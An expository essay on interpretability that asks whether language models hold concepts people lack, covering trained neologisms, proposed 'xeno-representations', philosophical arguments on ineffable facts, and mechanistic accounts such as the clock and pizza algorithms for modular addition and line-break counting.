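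Some of the other synonyms probably have a simpler origin. For the word that produces frequent use of "like", Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The researchers had initially copied that word's vector from "single". None of the five closed more than 5 per cent of the gap, so Gemma seems to have described the vector's starting point and missed what training had added.

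Sensible synonyms could also fail. Gemma gave "detailed" as a synonym for the long-text word, yet requests for a detailed answer made its answers slightly shorter, at 733 words instead of 778. Together with the result for "lack", this means that readers cannot tell from plausibility which words in a model's account of itself relate to its behaviour, so the important words need testing one by one. The tests so far mostly concern words that people put into prompts. They leave open whether a model that writes "I gave a detailed answer" is using "detailed" in a shifted sense of its own.

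### Whose concepts the words name

Each of the seven properties began as an English instruction. The short examples came from telling a model to be as concise as possible, and the flattering ones from telling it to flatter the user. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a new word for something people had already described in a sentence or two, which is when a new word is least needed.

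The results for control support this. Hewitt and colleagues trained five more words on properties from AxBench, a set of tests for steering models, such as references to islands or to payment. On a scale from 0 to 2, the words scored between 1.54 and 1.91, and prompts that stated the property in English scored between 1.72 and 1.92. Park and colleagues repeated the method on another small model, Mistral 7B. Their word for brief answers closed 95.5 per cent of the gap, while the English instruction used to produce the training data closed 94.8 per cent. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the word closed 69.2 per cent and the English instruction 85.7 per cent. When asked about the trained word, their model occasionally produced invented terms such as "poornessily", which Park and colleagues suspect were garbled attempts to write the trained word.

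Berthon and colleagues found a case in which a name helped models more than a description. They gave several open models three worked examples of XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Adding the keyword "XOR" improved accuracy substantially more than adding a sentence that explained the rule. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the keyword nor the description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times more common than "XNOR" in recent writing, so it probably appeared often enough in the models' training data to become associated with a procedure. A widely used word can thus give a model access to more than its definition does, although in this case the word came from human writing and named an operation people already understood.

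Two experiments come closer to a concept that originates in the model. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them all. They trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that it would stand for Gemma's own notion of a good answer. Using the word to request "extremely good" answers produced effusive, richly worded text. Using it to request the opposite produced refusals, even though the training had never included such requests. On Gemma's five-point scale, the effusive answers averaged 3.8 and the refusals 3.2. The word therefore revealed something about Gemma's preferences, but the finding was easy to describe in English, and the question put to Gemma already relied on the human idea of quality.

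The later paper includes a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Nobody had written down what such answers have in common. After training, Gemma produced them 67 per cent of the time when asked, compared with 28 per cent when it had five examples in the prompt instead. Gemma was not simply giving shorter answers, since only 4 per cent were short when it was asked for probable answers containing numbers. This is perhaps the best evidence that a word can mark a distinction which no person has spelled out. But the word works as a designation, because Gemma can act on it while a person who reads the scores still doesn't know what makes an answer more probable for Gemini.

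More recent work casts doubt on whether a model could always supply the missing explanation. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) sought words for harmful traits as part of a method for keeping those traits out of a model's normal behaviour. In a pilot, they trained words with requests of the form "Give me a *c* answer", as Hewitt and colleagues had done, then tested whether the model could use each word as a name. The model had to recognise the trait in a new answer, and to pick the same answer from a pair regardless of which came first. The words failed in 11 of 12 conditions. Words trained on direct questions, such as whether an answer contained *c*, nearly always passed. The tests resembled the direct-question training, which favoured those words, but the comparison still shows that a word can steer a model without serving as a name for the trait.

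Models can learn to use a new word accurately and still define it poorly. Africa and Holmes used direct questions to teach three larger models a word for reckless advice about extreme sports. The models applied it to new examples with at least 93 per cent accuracy. Each then gave 90 one-word answers about what it meant. Qwen's most frequent answer was "imbalance", while "risky", "careless" and "negligence" together made up 10 of the 90. Gemma's was "understand", and none of its common answers related to danger. OLMo mostly gave words like "entity" and "object", which it also gave when the new word's vector was an untrained copy of the one for "thing". Longer questioning might have drawn out more, as it did for Hewitt and colleagues, but the researchers could tell these definitions were poor because they already knew what the word meant.

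Nobody would know the answer in advance for a concept that began in the machine, but the railway company could still run the experiment. Its researchers could collect pairs of outputs with feature 2071 amplified and suppressed, train a word on the contrast, and ask the model to define it. They could use plug-in evaluation to test whether the definition changed how the model handled complaints. Then they could give the clerk the definition and a new batch of complaints, and count how many she sorted correctly.

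## The view that some machine distinctions have no human counterpart

A word for feature 2071 would let the railway company's clerk talk about it, but she might never see what the marked complaints have in common. Pierucci and colleagues take that possibility seriously, and use the term "xeno-representations" (from the Greek for "foreign") for distinctions in a model that no human concept adequately matches.

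A new combination of familiar parts, such as a mermaid, does not count. Pierucci and colleagues contrast it with the question of what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system cannot prove about itself. People have no scale with those two things at its ends. In a model, both correspond to lists of numbers, so the halfway point is easy to calculate:

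z = ½ z_love + ½ z_Gödel.

Any two lists of numbers have an average, so the average is not significant on its own. It would matter only if the model used states near it, and if pushing the model towards those states changed its output in a regular way that no existing concept captured.

So far, researchers have mostly found familiar things inside models, such as refusal, sentiment and place names. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in such a large universe, and they blame the search methods. A probe, a small classifier that detects a property in activations, needs examples that somebody has already labelled. Even when researchers find features without labels, they tend to count them as successes only after naming them. This criticism is fair, but researchers would also find only familiar things if models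 contained nothing else.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that generally intelligent neural networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and impossible for people to understand. Because the conjecture covers only vital concepts, a model could have hundreds of incomprehensible quirks without refuting it, as long as they made little difference to what the model did.

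### How to look for one

Pierucci and colleagues outline a search in which researchers interpret a pattern only as the last step. Researchers first look for a pattern that recurs in the model's internal states across many prompts and datasets, whether a dictionary feature, a direction, a curved surface or something spread over several layers. They need a fixed procedure for finding and measuring it, and it helps if a second method finds the same pattern.

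They then test whether the pattern has any effect. If Z is the strength of the pattern and Y is something measurable in the output, they check whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

where "do" means that they set the value themselves and δ is the amount they add. They also replace the pattern with some neutral value. Zero may be the wrong choice, just as a reading of zero on a thermometer doesn't mean that there is no temperature. Any large enough push disrupts a model, so they compare the results with random pushes of the same size on the same inputs. Finally, they repeat the test on fresh data with a procedure fixed in advance, because anyone who searches through thousands of patterns and outcomes will find some striking coincidences.

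The effect need not make sense to anyone. One example in the proposal is a pattern that makes the first and fifteenth words of a reply more likely to both contain the letter *a*. But the pattern must have some effect. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which dictionary features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little influence on the model's computation.

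Next, the researchers map how the pattern relates to others, such as which ones it resembles and what it produces in combination with them. This can be informative without explaining the pattern. The researchers try to interpret the pattern only after this mapping. It becomes a candidate for a distinction with no human counterpart if it is stable and affects the model, but every attempt to say what it represents gives an answer that is weak or keeps changing.

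Feature 2071 does well on these tests, but it might be a mixture of two ordinary features, one for customers who have complained before and one for customers travelling with children. A larger dictionary might separate them, which would explain the feature. The last test always has this weakness, because it relies on people having failed to find an interpretation. That failure is better evidence if people have tried several methods of labelling on the feature and on its possible parts.

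Pierucci and colleagues name several possible kinds of xeno-representation, such as the "syntactic braid" and the "xenofold", but they describe all their examples as hypothetical and do not report finding any. One of these, the "echoid", would make words far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of their spelling. They admit that people could fully describe an echoid once they found one, so it does not seem to fit their definition.

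They also suggest where such distinctions might arise. An electronic nose records how an array of gas sensors responds over time, and a model trained on those signals may group them in ways that match no smell people recognise. Training models to cooperate is another possible source. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, whose agents started with human language and drifted away from it when their reward depended only on a non-linguistic task. However, a private code can have ordinary meanings, so this drift doesn't show that the agents acquired foreign concepts.

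### What counting can show

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than descriptions. They treat a property as the set of all internal states that have it. For example, "activation along the refusal direction is above a certain threshold" picks out one set. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one could list all possible descriptions, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. This makes the descriptions countable, which means that a numbered list can include every one of them, even if the list never ends.

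Suppose a model had infinitely many states, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and we had a numbered list of their properties, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. We can define a property Q that z₁ has exactly if it lacks P₁, that z₂ has exactly if it lacks P₂, and so on. Q is not on the list, because it differs from P₁ on the first state, from P₂ on the second, and from every other listed property on the corresponding state. This is a version of a proof by the mathematician Georg Cantor, and it means that no numbered list can contain all the properties. Since all the descriptions can be put in a numbered list, some properties have no description.

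The proof is valid, but no real model has infinitely many states, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. Computers store each number with limited precision. A model with N possible states has 2^N possible properties, and a long enough text could specify any of them by listing the states that have it. The problem is then length, since most properties have no short description.

That is also true of very simple things. A grid of 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, can form 2^100 pictures, or about 1.3 × 10^30. These pictures have 2^(2^100) possible properties. There are only about 2^8,300 passages of 500 tokens, so nearly all the properties are too complicated to describe in any text a person could read. Yet nobody thinks such grids are beyond human understanding, because nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of pictures that no one has any reason to describe.

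A neural network can't represent most of these properties either. Suppose a network design has a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, and gives a yes-or-no answer about each picture. There are 2^16,000,000,000 ways to set the parameters, so networks of this design can pick out at most that many properties, a vanishingly small share of all possible properties. People and networks can each represent only a tiny share, and counting can't show whether either set contains the other.

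The argument also doesn't apply to xeno-representations for another reason. Researchers must be able to find a xeno-representation by following a procedure, and any procedure they can follow has a finite write-up. That write-up counts as a description in the sense that the proof uses, so the properties that Cantor's method shows to be indescribable can't be among the candidates. The proposed search is for things that people can designate but not interpret, and the argument is only about designation. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that whether trained models represent anything outside human concepts is an empirical question.

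### Facts that people may be unable to state

Philosophers have other reasons to think that human concepts might be too limited. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, pointed out that a person could know everything about how a bat's sonar works and still not know what perceiving by sonar is like for the bat. He thought there might be facts that humans could never comprehend, even if the species lasted forever, because human minds are not built to use the concepts required. He noted that infinite numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Cantor discovered them. This helps show that facts don't depend on anyone knowing them, but it isn't an example of a fact beyond human concepts, because people did come to understand infinite numbers.

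Nagel's bat is a case of partial failure, since people can say a great deal about bats but lack the experience of being one. A biologist can explain that the sonar distinguishes a near moth from a far one, which is the kind of information the railway company lacks about feature 2071. The bat therefore makes it easier to imagine a limit on human understanding, but it doesn't show that any animal or machine sorts things in a way people could not describe.

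In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2016), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber asks whether there are facts that people could not represent in thought or language even with unlimited time and memory. He sets aside the difficulty of conveying experience, as when a person who says "I can't tell you how happy I am" can say how happy she is but can't make her listener feel it. He gives four reasons to think there are such facts. First, human minds evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, so it would be surprising if they could represent everything. Second, a honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that Greece has an economic crisis, and other beings might be as far above people as people are above bees. Third, there seem to be more facts than sentences, which is the counting argument again. Fourth, if human thought covered all of reality, the match would need an explanation.

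The honeybee is the most persuasive of these examples, but a defender of existing language can reply that people, unlike bees, can combine words without limit. There may therefore be no comparable step beyond human language. Nobody has shown this, but the possibility means that the honeybee example alone doesn't settle the question.

On Hofweber's test, a fact is beyond people if a being who understood it and spoke their language fluently could not communicate it to them however hard it tried. Giving the fact a name would not count as communicating it. If aliens told us that something "is wallereanesfsa", we could repeat the sentence and even say something true, but we wouldn't understand it. Pruss (2025) shows in *The unthinkable and the ineffable* how easy naming is. If Alice is thinking about exactly one fact, anyone can stipulate that the sentence "Xyzzies" expresses that fact. This would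 fail only if nobody could think about the fact without also thinking about others, leaving no way to single it out. Something similar could happen in a network if two features were always active together and no intervention could separate them.

Language models are fluent, but they may not be good subjects for this test, because a model that fails to explain one of its features may have no access to that feature. In that case, the failure is not evidence about the limits of human concepts.

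Hofweber thinks the serious limits would lie in the structure of thought, because names are easy to supply. "The carriage is cold" attributes a property to an object. "The carriage is cold because the heater broke" has a different form, and people couldn't state explanations without a word like "because". There may be other forms that human thought lacks. Labeling a feature "angry customer" assumes that it marks a property complaints either have or lack, and that form might not suit a pattern spread over many layers and steps.

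If there are ineffable facts, it is odd that nobody seems to run into them. Hofweber explains this by analogy with whole numbers. Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number, so someone who had only those operations would never come across ½. Human concepts may be closed in a similar way, so that people who can represent an event can also represent its cause.

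This idea, which Hofweber calls the sub-algebra hypothesis, is a problem for Pierucci and colleagues. They want to find internal states that cause observable behaviour, such as referring a complaint. People can represent that behaviour, so if the hypothesis holds here, they can represent its cause too. However many ineffable facts there were, none would then be needed to explain a model's output. But Hofweber proposed the hypothesis to account for ordinary inquiry, where nobody had noticed a gap, and neural networks could be an exception.

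Hofweber also questions whether facts are things that exist independently of people's descriptions of them. "She wants a unicorn" implies "she wants something", although there is no unicorn for her to want. "Something" here generalises over ways of completing the sentence rather than picking out an object. If "every fact" works similarly, it generalises over what people can say in their own language, and the claim that people can state every fact is almost automatically true. He finds the case for this reading good but not conclusive. Even if the reading is correct, the clerk would still be unable to sort the complaints.

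### Too little translation and too much

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that some beings might have a whole system of concepts that nobody could translate into ours. Such a system would have to be a set of largely true sentences with no translation. But to know what it takes for a foreign sentence to be true, we have to translate it. We know that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German. An interpreter would not help, because if a visitor from Saturn told us that he was translating from the language of Pluto, we would have to translate his Saturnian ourselves to know that he had said so.

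The argument applies only to a total failure of translation, which nobody attributes to language models. The models answer complaints in English, and Pierucci and colleagues expect their concepts to overlap heavily with human ones because people wrote most of the training text. Davidson accepts that one language may have simple terms with no match in another, and he says people can make sense of such a gap if translation around it mostly works. The railway company can state exactly where its gap is because the clerk and the researchers agree about what each complaint says and which complaints activate feature 2071.

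Davidson's separate argument about partial failure does bear on xeno-representations. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl. Both boats have two masts but differ in the position of the smaller one. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. In Davidson's view, no general principle or evidence can force us to decide whether someone has different beliefs or different concepts.

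If a model's sentiment feature treats "great, another delay" as praise, the model may have a concept of sentiment that differs from ours, or it may have the ordinary concept and have missed the sarcasm. Researchers can check whether other parts of the model represent the sarcasm, and whether passing that information to the feature changes its response. The results may make one explanation much more plausible. Without such checks, a strange pattern of responses is weak evidence for a strange concept, because an ordinary concept applied badly could produce the same pattern.

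In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a different problem, that there may be too many translations. He imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" fits as well, because the two are always present together. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the word for "same", and translating it differently can make both readings fit the answer. Quine claimed that two complete translation manuals could fit everything people were disposed to say and still contradict each other. Bostrom explains in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that each manual works by itself, but a mixture of two generally does not.

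On Quine's account translation succeeds, so his argument doesn't support the claim that models have concepts people lack. But it weakens one proposed sign of a xeno-representation, that labels keep changing while the pattern stays the same. If Quine is right, that could happen even with a feature that detects rabbits. His thesis is controversial, and it concerns behaviour, whereas interpretability researchers can also look inside the model. Even so, no experiment could decide between two labels that made the same prediction for every input and intervention.

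Quine later also gave a reason not to demand too much of a translation. In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), he credits Jeremy Bentham with seeing that a person can explain a term without finding a synonym for it or an object it stands for. It is enough to show how to translate every whole sentence that contains the term. For example, "the average passenger" does not refer to an actual person, but "the average passenger makes 1.7 complaints" means that the number of complaints divided by the number of passengers is 1.7. People might be able to explain a feature with no good label in the same way, if they could translate whole statements about when it is active and what it does.

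### Limits of language and limits of people

The clerk may fail to understand a feature only because she lacks a word for a concept she could grasp. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). English speakers can see the difference, and someone who needs to mention it often can borrow the two words.

A new word would not help if the obstacle were memory. Hofweber imagines a record of the distance between every two grains of sand on Earth. Anyone could state one of these distances, but nobody would live long enough to state them all. Feature 2071 might similarly follow a rule with 300 exceptions, each easy to understand. The clerk would not have the whole rule in mind at once, but she could use a checklist or have a computer program apply the rule.

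She might also be overlooking something simple. If the feature responded to two spaces after a full stop, she could explain it in one sentence, but she might read complaints for years without noticing the spaces. She would notice them if they were highlighted. She would need an instrument to detect patterns in images that people cannot see at all.

Other distinctions take practice to learn. A doctor learns to recognise a faint fracture on an X-ray by judging hundreds of images and finding out which judgements were wrong. A definition is a poor substitute for that practice. The clerk had 200 marked complaints but no chance to practise, so her failure doesn't show that she couldn't learn the distinction.

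The company could try each of these remedies in turn and see whether she sorted new complaints better. An improvement would help show what had been in her way. If nothing worked, the feature might be a true xeno-representation, or she might have had a bad teacher or too little time. Failed lessons, however many, can't establish that it is a xeno-representation, because Hofweber's test requires that no help could ever succeed.

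## Do models compute in ways people had not described?

Researchers can take some trained networks apart to check whether they use a method that people had never written down. In the clearest case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a single-layer transformer that could do only one kind of sum.

### Addition as rotation

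The sum was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers below 113 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A clock does the same with 12, since three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those answers and failed on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the others right too, so it had learned some general method. Its training data contained only pairs of numbers and their answers, with no prose.

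Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's parameters and activations. The network places each number on a circle, as a clock does with the hours. If p is 113 and each step from one number to the next covers k/p of a full turn, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle, which fix the point's position. Its attention heads and MLP then combine the two numbers according to identities from school trigonometry:

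cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Here x and y are the angles for a and b, so this step adds the angles. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest. Leaving out some weights, the score is

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over a few values of k. For the correct c, every angle in the formula is a whole number of turns, and the cosine of a whole number of turns is 1, the largest value a cosine can have.

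The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 can be worked out by hand with one circle and k = 1. The number 5 sits five-sevenths of the way round, where the cosine is −0.22 and the sine is −0.97. For 4, they are −0.90 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97. These are the cosine and sine for 2, which is the right answer because 9 − 7 = 2. In the scoring step, c = 2 scores cos(2π × 7/7) = 1 and c = 3 scores cos(2π × 6/7) ≈ 0.62. The answer 1 also scores 0.62, and the other four score below zero.

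With 113 numbers on one such circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the answers on either side of it 0.998, so a small error could lead to the wrong answer. The trained network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

This account covers nearly everything that this one network does. Nanda and colleagues tested it by removing or replacing parts of the network's computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, but deleting everything except the five improved them. That second deletion reduced the loss, a penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions, by 70 per cent, so the part that the account leaves out was, if anything, making the predictions worse. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP with simple formulas in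 sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged.

The method also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures also turned them into periodic features and combined these using the same identities. But both networks performed modular addition, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related tasks, points out that the Fourier transforms in Nanda and colleagues' account are specific to that task.

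### Another method for the same sums

Training does not always produce this method, even for modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues call it the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), and note that it requires the network to multiply its inputs, which attention heads can do. They trained a network to add modulo 59 using attention that gave every position equal weight and so could not help with multiplication. The network still got every sum right, using a method they call the pizza algorithm.

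A network can add two numbers on a clock face by averaging their positions. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4 on a clock, and the midpoint of each pair falls on the line through 2 and 8. For pairs that add up to 5, the midpoints fall on the line that passes halfway between 2 and 3 and halfway between 8 and 9. The network can therefore find the sum by checking which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

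The score for one circle is then

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and it can be small. In the example modulo 7, the first factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4, so the right answer scores 0.90 and its nearest rivals score 0.56. For 6 + 3, which has the same answer, the factor is 0.22, and the scores drop to 0.22 and 0.14. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so it can't be used to tell the two sums apart. The network uses several circles to avoid this problem, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. It got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

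The two methods give the same answers, so Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell them apart. When they isolated individual circles in the network without normal attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

### Addition in full language models

A network that does nothing but modular addition has little in common with a language model that learned arithmetic along with everything else. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar machinery in three models with six to eight billion parameters, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a by a mixture of nine quantities: a itself, plus

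cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This is called a generalised helix because a point that moves steadily forward while going round in circles traces a helix. The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with T = 2 separates odd from even. To add 37 and 48 on the last-digit circle, a model would go seven-tenths of a turn and then another eight-tenths, ending at five-tenths, which matches the last digit of 85. On the circle with T = 100, it would end at 85 hundredths of a turn.

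To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, the one they studied most closely, a sum with the wrong first number. They then pasted in a helix for the right number and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the most effective layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they pasted in the real activation. The helix's nine quantities thus had 86 per cent of the effect of the activation's 4,096 numbers. A polynomial with as many terms raised the score by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order did not work.

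The researchers also traced how GPT-J adds the two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last position in the text. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When the researchers kept about 1 per cent of the neurons and set the rest to their average values, GPT-J could still complete 80 per cent of the sums. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with helix formulas preserved about three-quarters of that performance.

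Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the helices using trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that step, and they say that Nanda and colleagues couldn't either. The helix was also a poorer fit for some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues give a rival account, in which language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, each implemented by particular neurons. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to work out a rough total and an exact last digit along separate paths. These accounts may overlap, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could count as a rule of thumb or as part of the last-digit circle.

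### Counting characters without seeing them

People do addition deliberately, but they don't usually need to calculate where to break a line of text, because they can see when the line is full. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., October 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to put a line break. Much of the text that models train on has a fixed maximum line width, so predicting the next token includes predicting line breaks. The model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which do not include the length of each word.

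One test passage has a maximum line width of 50 characters, and its last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line is 42 characters long, and adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51. To know that the word won't fit, the model has to estimate the length of the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the difference with the length of a word it has not yet written. Several attention heads estimate the current length by counting the tokens since the last line break, at roughly four characters each, and correcting for longer or shorter tokens.

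The model does not store the count as a single number that grows. It stores it as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. Dictionary features mark out overlapping stretches of this curve, for instance one for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for about 45 to 65. The curve makes comparison possible. An attention head compares two lists of numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If the count i and the line width w were just lengths along one direction, the result would keep growing as either one grew, with no peak near the end of the line. On a curve, each count points in its own direction. In a simplified version with a single circle, where each character is a turn of θ, a head can rotate one of the two by an extra d characters and get

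cos(θ(w − i − d)),

which peaks when exactly d characters remain. Several heads use different values of d, and together they pin down the remaining space. This is the clock's trick again, with subtraction in place of addition.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by deleting the six dimensions that hold the count, which harmed predictions much more where the next token was a line break than elsewhere. They also swapped in the average activation for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line. They then used the account to find a new failure. They had noticed that some counting heads respond to "@@", which in records of changes to computer code marks a place where the count might restart. Inserting "@@" into the passage about aluminium, without changing the length of the line, drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction.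 Most of the other 180 pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect.

Their geometric rule for the final decision also works fairly well on ordinary text. Given one position followed by a line break and one that isn't, it ranks the two correctly 91 per cent of the time. But they did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens and its own uncertainty.

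### What was new, and how people described it

The models in these accounts use known mathematics in new ways. The angle identities go back to ancient astronomy, and any mathematician would recognise the step from remainders to rotations. Neuroscientists had also found cells in animals' brains that respond to particular ranges of position, much as the line-length features do. But no textbook teaches addition by summing cosine waves over every possible answer, and Zhong and colleagues describe the pizza algorithm as "previously undescribed, less intuitive, but comprehensible". GPT-J came out in 2021, before the papers that described the clock, so it can't have learned the method from them.

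These computations are unprecedented, but they operate on human concepts that already have names ("angle", "last digit" and "characters left on the line"). They are evidence that people can explain an unfamiliar method, but they don't show what would happen with a new concept.

The descriptions also rely on more than words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates the idea behind the clock, treating numbers as rotations and combining them, from the trigonometry that carries it out. The other accounts can be divided similarly.

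| Mechanism | What a sentence conveys | What the formula adds | What a diagram makes easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Turn the numbers into angles and add them | How several waves single out one answer | Seeing why the sum wraps round |
| Pizza | Average two points and find the nearest line | How the signal weakens for some pairs | Seeing why opposite points fail |
| Number helix | Track the size, the last digit and a few other cycles | A prediction for each activation that researchers can paste in | Seeing the cycles separately |
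| Line length | Compare the space left with the next word | Where each head's response peaks | Seeing how one curve rotates onto another |

Someone who had read only the sentences could explain the methods but could not predict that the pizza network's scores would be lower for 6 + 3 than for 5 + 4. Diagrams have limits too. The line-length curve has six dimensions, so its discoverers drew it three dimensions at a time.

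Descriptions of a real network are hard to grade because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues avoided this problem in *FIND* (2023) by writing more than 2,000 functions, some with deliberate irregularities, and asking language models to describe them. GPT-4, which could run each function on inputs of its choice, performed best. For functions that alter strings of letters, its Python code passed 23 per cent of the time and its English descriptions passed 82 per cent of the time.

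The English descriptions and the code were tested differently, so the results do not show that English worked better. The code had to reproduce the function's output exactly, while the English only had to help another model pick the function's output from three examples. An easier test can make prose seem more successful than code. Suppose a function moves the last letter of a word one place along the alphabet and then reverses the word, so that "apple" becomes "flppa". The description "it reverses the word and changes a letter" would often be good enough to pick out "flppa", but nobody could use it to work out what happens to "carriage".

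Overall, GPT-4 failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the figure is a poor guide to what machines can do now. But the researchers had written a description of every function, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that no description exists. The line-length features, which come from a real model, were also hard to describe at first. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could not tell them apart until they tried them on text wrapped at known widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeated the work on other models, found that automatic labels often missed what such features do in counting.

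### The mechanisms nobody wrote up

All the mechanisms so far have descriptions, but researchers would have had trouble publishing them otherwise, so these cases can't show what share of mechanisms people can describe. The researchers also chose cases that looked promising. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model does consistently well, because the mechanisms are likely to be crisper. Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on GPT-J because its MLPs are simple, and avoided numbers longer than one token.

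"The Clock and the Pizza" gives a rare look at what a published explanation can leave out. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks on a simple task, adding numbers the way one adds hours on a clock, and kept those that learned to do it perfectly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles cleanly enough to pass the researchers' test. Some of the others arranged them along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for future study. The test was strict, and they saw signs of the pizza algorithm in some networks that failed it, but the main analysis still left out about two-thirds of the one-layer networks.

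Some mechanisms may simply need long, untidy descriptions. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes use different procedures for variations of the same task, seemingly arbitrarily. It compares this to a person checking the weather before brushing their teeth because they always use a pink toothbrush when it rains.

Image classifiers pose a different difficulty because they can learn from patterns that people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mistake a dog, for example, for a cat. They labelled that picture "cat" and trained a new classifier on thousands of similar pictures, all with labels that looked wrong to people. The new classifier still recognised ordinary photographs of cats far more often than chance, so the invisible patterns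 must carry real information about what cats look like. A researcher can specify such a pattern exactly, pixel by pixel, without being able to say what it represents.

Later work makes the example less clear-cut. Ang Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, so some may be shortcuts tied to one kind of training. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two subtly altered pictures looked more like a cat, and the participants' choices followed the alterations slightly more often than chance. The obstacle here is eyesight, and the patterns might still have simple descriptions in terms of something people can't see, as ultraviolet markings on flowers do.

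For language models, the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct is the closest thing to a measure of what remains undescribed. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries on GPT-4's activations. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions instead, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing part therefore has a large effect on the model's predictions, besides accounting for some of the variance in its activations.

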